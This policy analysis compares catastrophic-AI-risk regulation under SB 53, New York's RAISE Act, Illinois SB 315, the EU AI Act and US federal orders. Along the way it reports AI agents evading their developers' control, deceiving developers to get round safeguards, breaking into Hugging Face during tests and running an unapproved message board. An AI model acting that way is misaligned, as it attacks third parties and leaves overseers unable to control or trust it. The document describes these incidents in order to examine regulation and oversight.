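| Terms linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | Education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each) | Generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Words most closely tied to safety | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
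| What AI is, in Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | Infrastructure to keep stable |

A notified body is an organisation that checks whether a product meets EU rules. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct coordination even if the governments sincerely wanted to coordinate.

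The evidence for this is uneven. If the window moves one word at a time, as is usual, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 American windows, which suggests that the American texts, as Guo and Zhang processed them, contain each word once. By chance, "robustness" and "safety" would share about two windows. They share 14, so their score is high, but one sentence listing both words would be enough to produce it. "Harm" appears in 657 American windows and shares 147 of them with "safety", yet it scores only 0.18 because the measure is biased towards rare words.

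The European result is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, which corresponds to about nine mentions, nearly all of them close to *anquan*. Back-calculating from the published scores gives only about 2,000 windows for the American network, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China.

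It is also unclear whose policy the American texts represent. Biden's order has sections on schools, jobs and lending, which fits the finding about education, employment and finance, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A network built from Trump's 2026 orders would probably have "security" and "leadership" near its centre. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ.

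They go too far in rejecting the premise that governments are competing over a single asset. They argue that each government is dealing with a different object, but Washington and Beijing plainly want the same chips, however each defines safety.

Their argument is more useful for a narrow question, such as what counts as an AI incident. An American official would probably think of an agent that escapes a test, and a Chinese official might also think of generated text that threatens public order. If the two sides define an emergency differently, they might not use the channel when they need it. Bessent and He Lifeng could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a list of events that require a call, starting with an agent from one country breaking into computers in the other.

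## Catastrophic risk under civilian regulators in Europe and the American states

American and Chinese negotiators have not yet agreed on which AI incidents call for a warning to the other side. Some legislatures have already listed reportable AI incidents in law and chosen civilian bodies to receive the reports. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois gave the job to emergency planners, a financial regulator and state attorneys general. All these rules cover loss of control, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

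### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had an unusually direct link to the extinction warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement the year before, helped draft it. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' yearly reports and publish summaries of its findings.

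*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, calls the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist". It cites critics who say that such proposals steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from the harms AI causes now. As an example of the framing, it quotes a phrase about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which comes from an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators. The phrase is therefore better evidence of how the committee described the bill than of what companies would have had to do. According to the same analysis, the bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train.

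It is hard to show that SB 1047 diverted California from present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, including some on deepfakes. One of his objections to SB 1047 was that it ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. But nobody can know how many bills on discrimination or surveillance legislators might have written instead.

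After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* called the bill a "weaker sequel".

### One definition in three states

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

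- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. All three states also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked.

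By this definition, an incident that kills 51 people can be a catastrophe. That threshold is far below extinction, but it makes sense in a law because courts can count deaths and dollars, and incident reports are useful only if people survive to act on them.

The clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. If a criminal directs a model to shut down a hospital's network, the attack has human oversight, so the clause does not cover it, however much damage it does. The NSA's tests, by contrast, measure what a model can do when somebody asks it to attack. A model that attacks by itself is therefore both a federal and a state concern, but one that makes human hackers more dangerous is mainly a federal concern.

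SB 53 requires developers to report even less. Loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, bodily injury or the harm in the law's definition of catastrophe. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report on this attack, the best-known loss of control so far, unless the agents' unapproved message board counts as deception.

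The law is more demanding about what companies publish. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months or so, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers that the federal reviews miss, because companies submit models for those reviews only when the models are nearly ready for release.

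New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A financial regulator is an odd choice for a law that deals with biological weapons, though it has long experience of requiring large companies to report on their own activities.

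Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version that the General Assembly passed before the signing requires a yearly audit from 2028 by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive passages removed. As under the White House Accord, the auditor would mostly check whether the company had followed the law and its own framework, but the Illinois audit is compulsory.

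| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

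In all three states, a company has 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. Each state will release only anonymised information about incidents. Outsiders will therefore learn little about particular failures, although they can read the states' rules, which they cannot do with the NSA's.

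Legislators had wanted stronger laws. The original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the revision cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. Late changes to California's bill, listed by the California Legislature, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft of that bill would also have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

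None of the final laws lets a state block a model because it is dangerous. An attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework, but this power is limited when the framework contains few commitments. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than half an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

### The European rules on systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. The news site Arab48 notes that releasing a model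 openly does not exempt its developer from these duties, whereas the White House left open-weight models out of its reviews.

To help companies comply, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. Neither the state laws nor Trump's order covers harmful manipulation.

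The extinction warnings had some influence in Brussels. Bareis and colleagues note that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the warning's best-known signatories, became chair of a working group on the Code. But the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warnings may help explain why the EU's rules cover loss of control, but not why the EU decided to regulate AI.

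The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw or recall it from the market, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

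The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Some asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, asked about copyright and training data. The same civilian office therefore handles both authors' rights and the risk of AI agents escaping human control.

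Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents about the summer's break-ins insufficient. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that they had sent incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report does not help with incidents that the companies have not noticed.

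*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the most binding AI rules in these cases do not apply at the stage when agents have done the most alarming things.

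Virkkunen does not seem persuaded by the extinction warnings. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that such statements could be part of companies' marketing, but that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. She thinks the risks now are mainly in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons are a more serious worry for later. Cybersecurity was also the immediate concern of the American officials who drew up the NSA's role.

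### One cyberattack under two systems

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them. The table compares what would happen in Europe, if the developer had signed the Code, with what would happen under the American federal system.

| | European Union | United States, federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the ability | The AI Office, from the developer's safety report | The NSA and other officials, from testing the model |
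| When | Normally by the time the model goes on the European market | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, if the developer volunteers it |
| What officials can require | Documents, access for an evaluation, safety measures or withdrawal | Nothing under Executive Order 14409, though officials have used export controls |
| What happens after an attack | The developer must report a serious incident, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The order creates no duty to report |

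The Americans would probably understand the danger sooner and better. They would have the model itself and some of the world's most experienced hackers to test it, and they might know which foreign groups were looking for such a tool. The AI Office would start with a document the company wrote. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure facilities for testing models, but the office would still need people who can recognise a new way of breaking into a hospital's computers.

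The EU has much clearer power than American officials to act on what it learns. A law written for the purpose lets it order a company to fix a model and lets the company challenge the order in court. American officials have had to rely on goodwill or adapt other laws. That does not always make them weaker, since a single letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Fable 5 off the market. The European Commission has not yet tried to remove a model, so nobody knows how quickly it could.

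A European hospital would benefit most if the NSA found the flaw early and a regulator could require safeguards. But the NSA currently has no duty to tell the AI Office anything, and its results are classified.

### What the contrast can prove

The EU and the states were not free to put an intelligence agency in charge of AI, so their use of civilian regulators is not strong evidence about security framing. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member country, and the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission has no counterpart to the NSA. California could not have created one with access to federal secrets, so it chose among its existing departments. Guo and Zhang argue more generally that governments deal with new threats through their existing institutional habits, and the choice of regulators here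 fits that view.

Britain is a better test because it has powerful intelligence agencies and still left model testing to a civilian institute. The Biden administration did the same for most unclassified tests, even though the NSA was available. Both examples show that a government can take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and even call it a security matter, without giving an intelligence agency the main responsibility for it.

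The European and state laws are a better test of whether civilian regulators handle the issue differently from security agencies. Their scope is broader, covering biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. This may be partly due to timing, since California's legislators acted on a general forecast in 2025, while Trump acted after one model had frightened the banks. The difference in secrecy is smaller than critics of the NSA might expect, because the states also keep incident reports from the public.

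Outsiders have kept more access in Europe than in the United States, where the NSA's testing process has no equivalent of the EU's advisory bodies. The AI Act has an Advisory Forum with members from business and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected one co-chair from each group in November. The AI Office briefed the forum on its enforcement work, on incidents and on the automation of AI research. A panel of 60 scientists also advises the Commission. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, but these facts are on the public record.

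Civilian regulators may still neglect dangers that their methods are poorly suited to. A market regulator can supervise a company that sells models in Europe, but it has little power over a foreign army or a terrorist group that has stolen a model's weights. The AI Act leaves these threats to national governments, so European intelligence agencies could gain a large role in AI without any change to the law.

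### Washington's attempts to override the states

Civilian regulation of AI in the American states can continue only if the federal government allows it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order meant to override such laws, a week before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

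An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. Threatening to withhold that money can be effective against a poor state where many homes lack fast internet, but it evidently did not stop New York, or Illinois seven months later.

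Trump justified the order with the narrative of an AI race, but his legal grounds had little to do with security. He directed government lawyers to argue that state laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The only state law he singled out in the order, Colorado's, dealt with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk.

The security argument is fairly weak against the three catastrophe laws. They exempt lawful federal activity and let companies withhold information to protect national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Such duties are unlikely to slow American companies enough to help China. Trump would have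 a stronger case against a state that tried to block a model the Pentagon needed, but none of these laws does that.

The more ordinary argument for one national rule is that companies should not have to follow fifty different state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes three state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the same three "essentially a national framework". The second description seems more accurate for now, since the laws' definitions match and they differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fees. MultiState (2025) suggested that such similarity could help the laws survive a federal challenge.

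The states also prepared for a federal law they could accept. California may let companies follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify, because it requires no incident reports. Congress could still override all three state laws with a weaker one, and SB 53 expressly gives federal law precedence.

Congress had still not set a national standard when Illinois passed its law in July 2026. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken on advising on AI laws, so the administration has not given up on a national standard. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, about a month before Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is expected to report.
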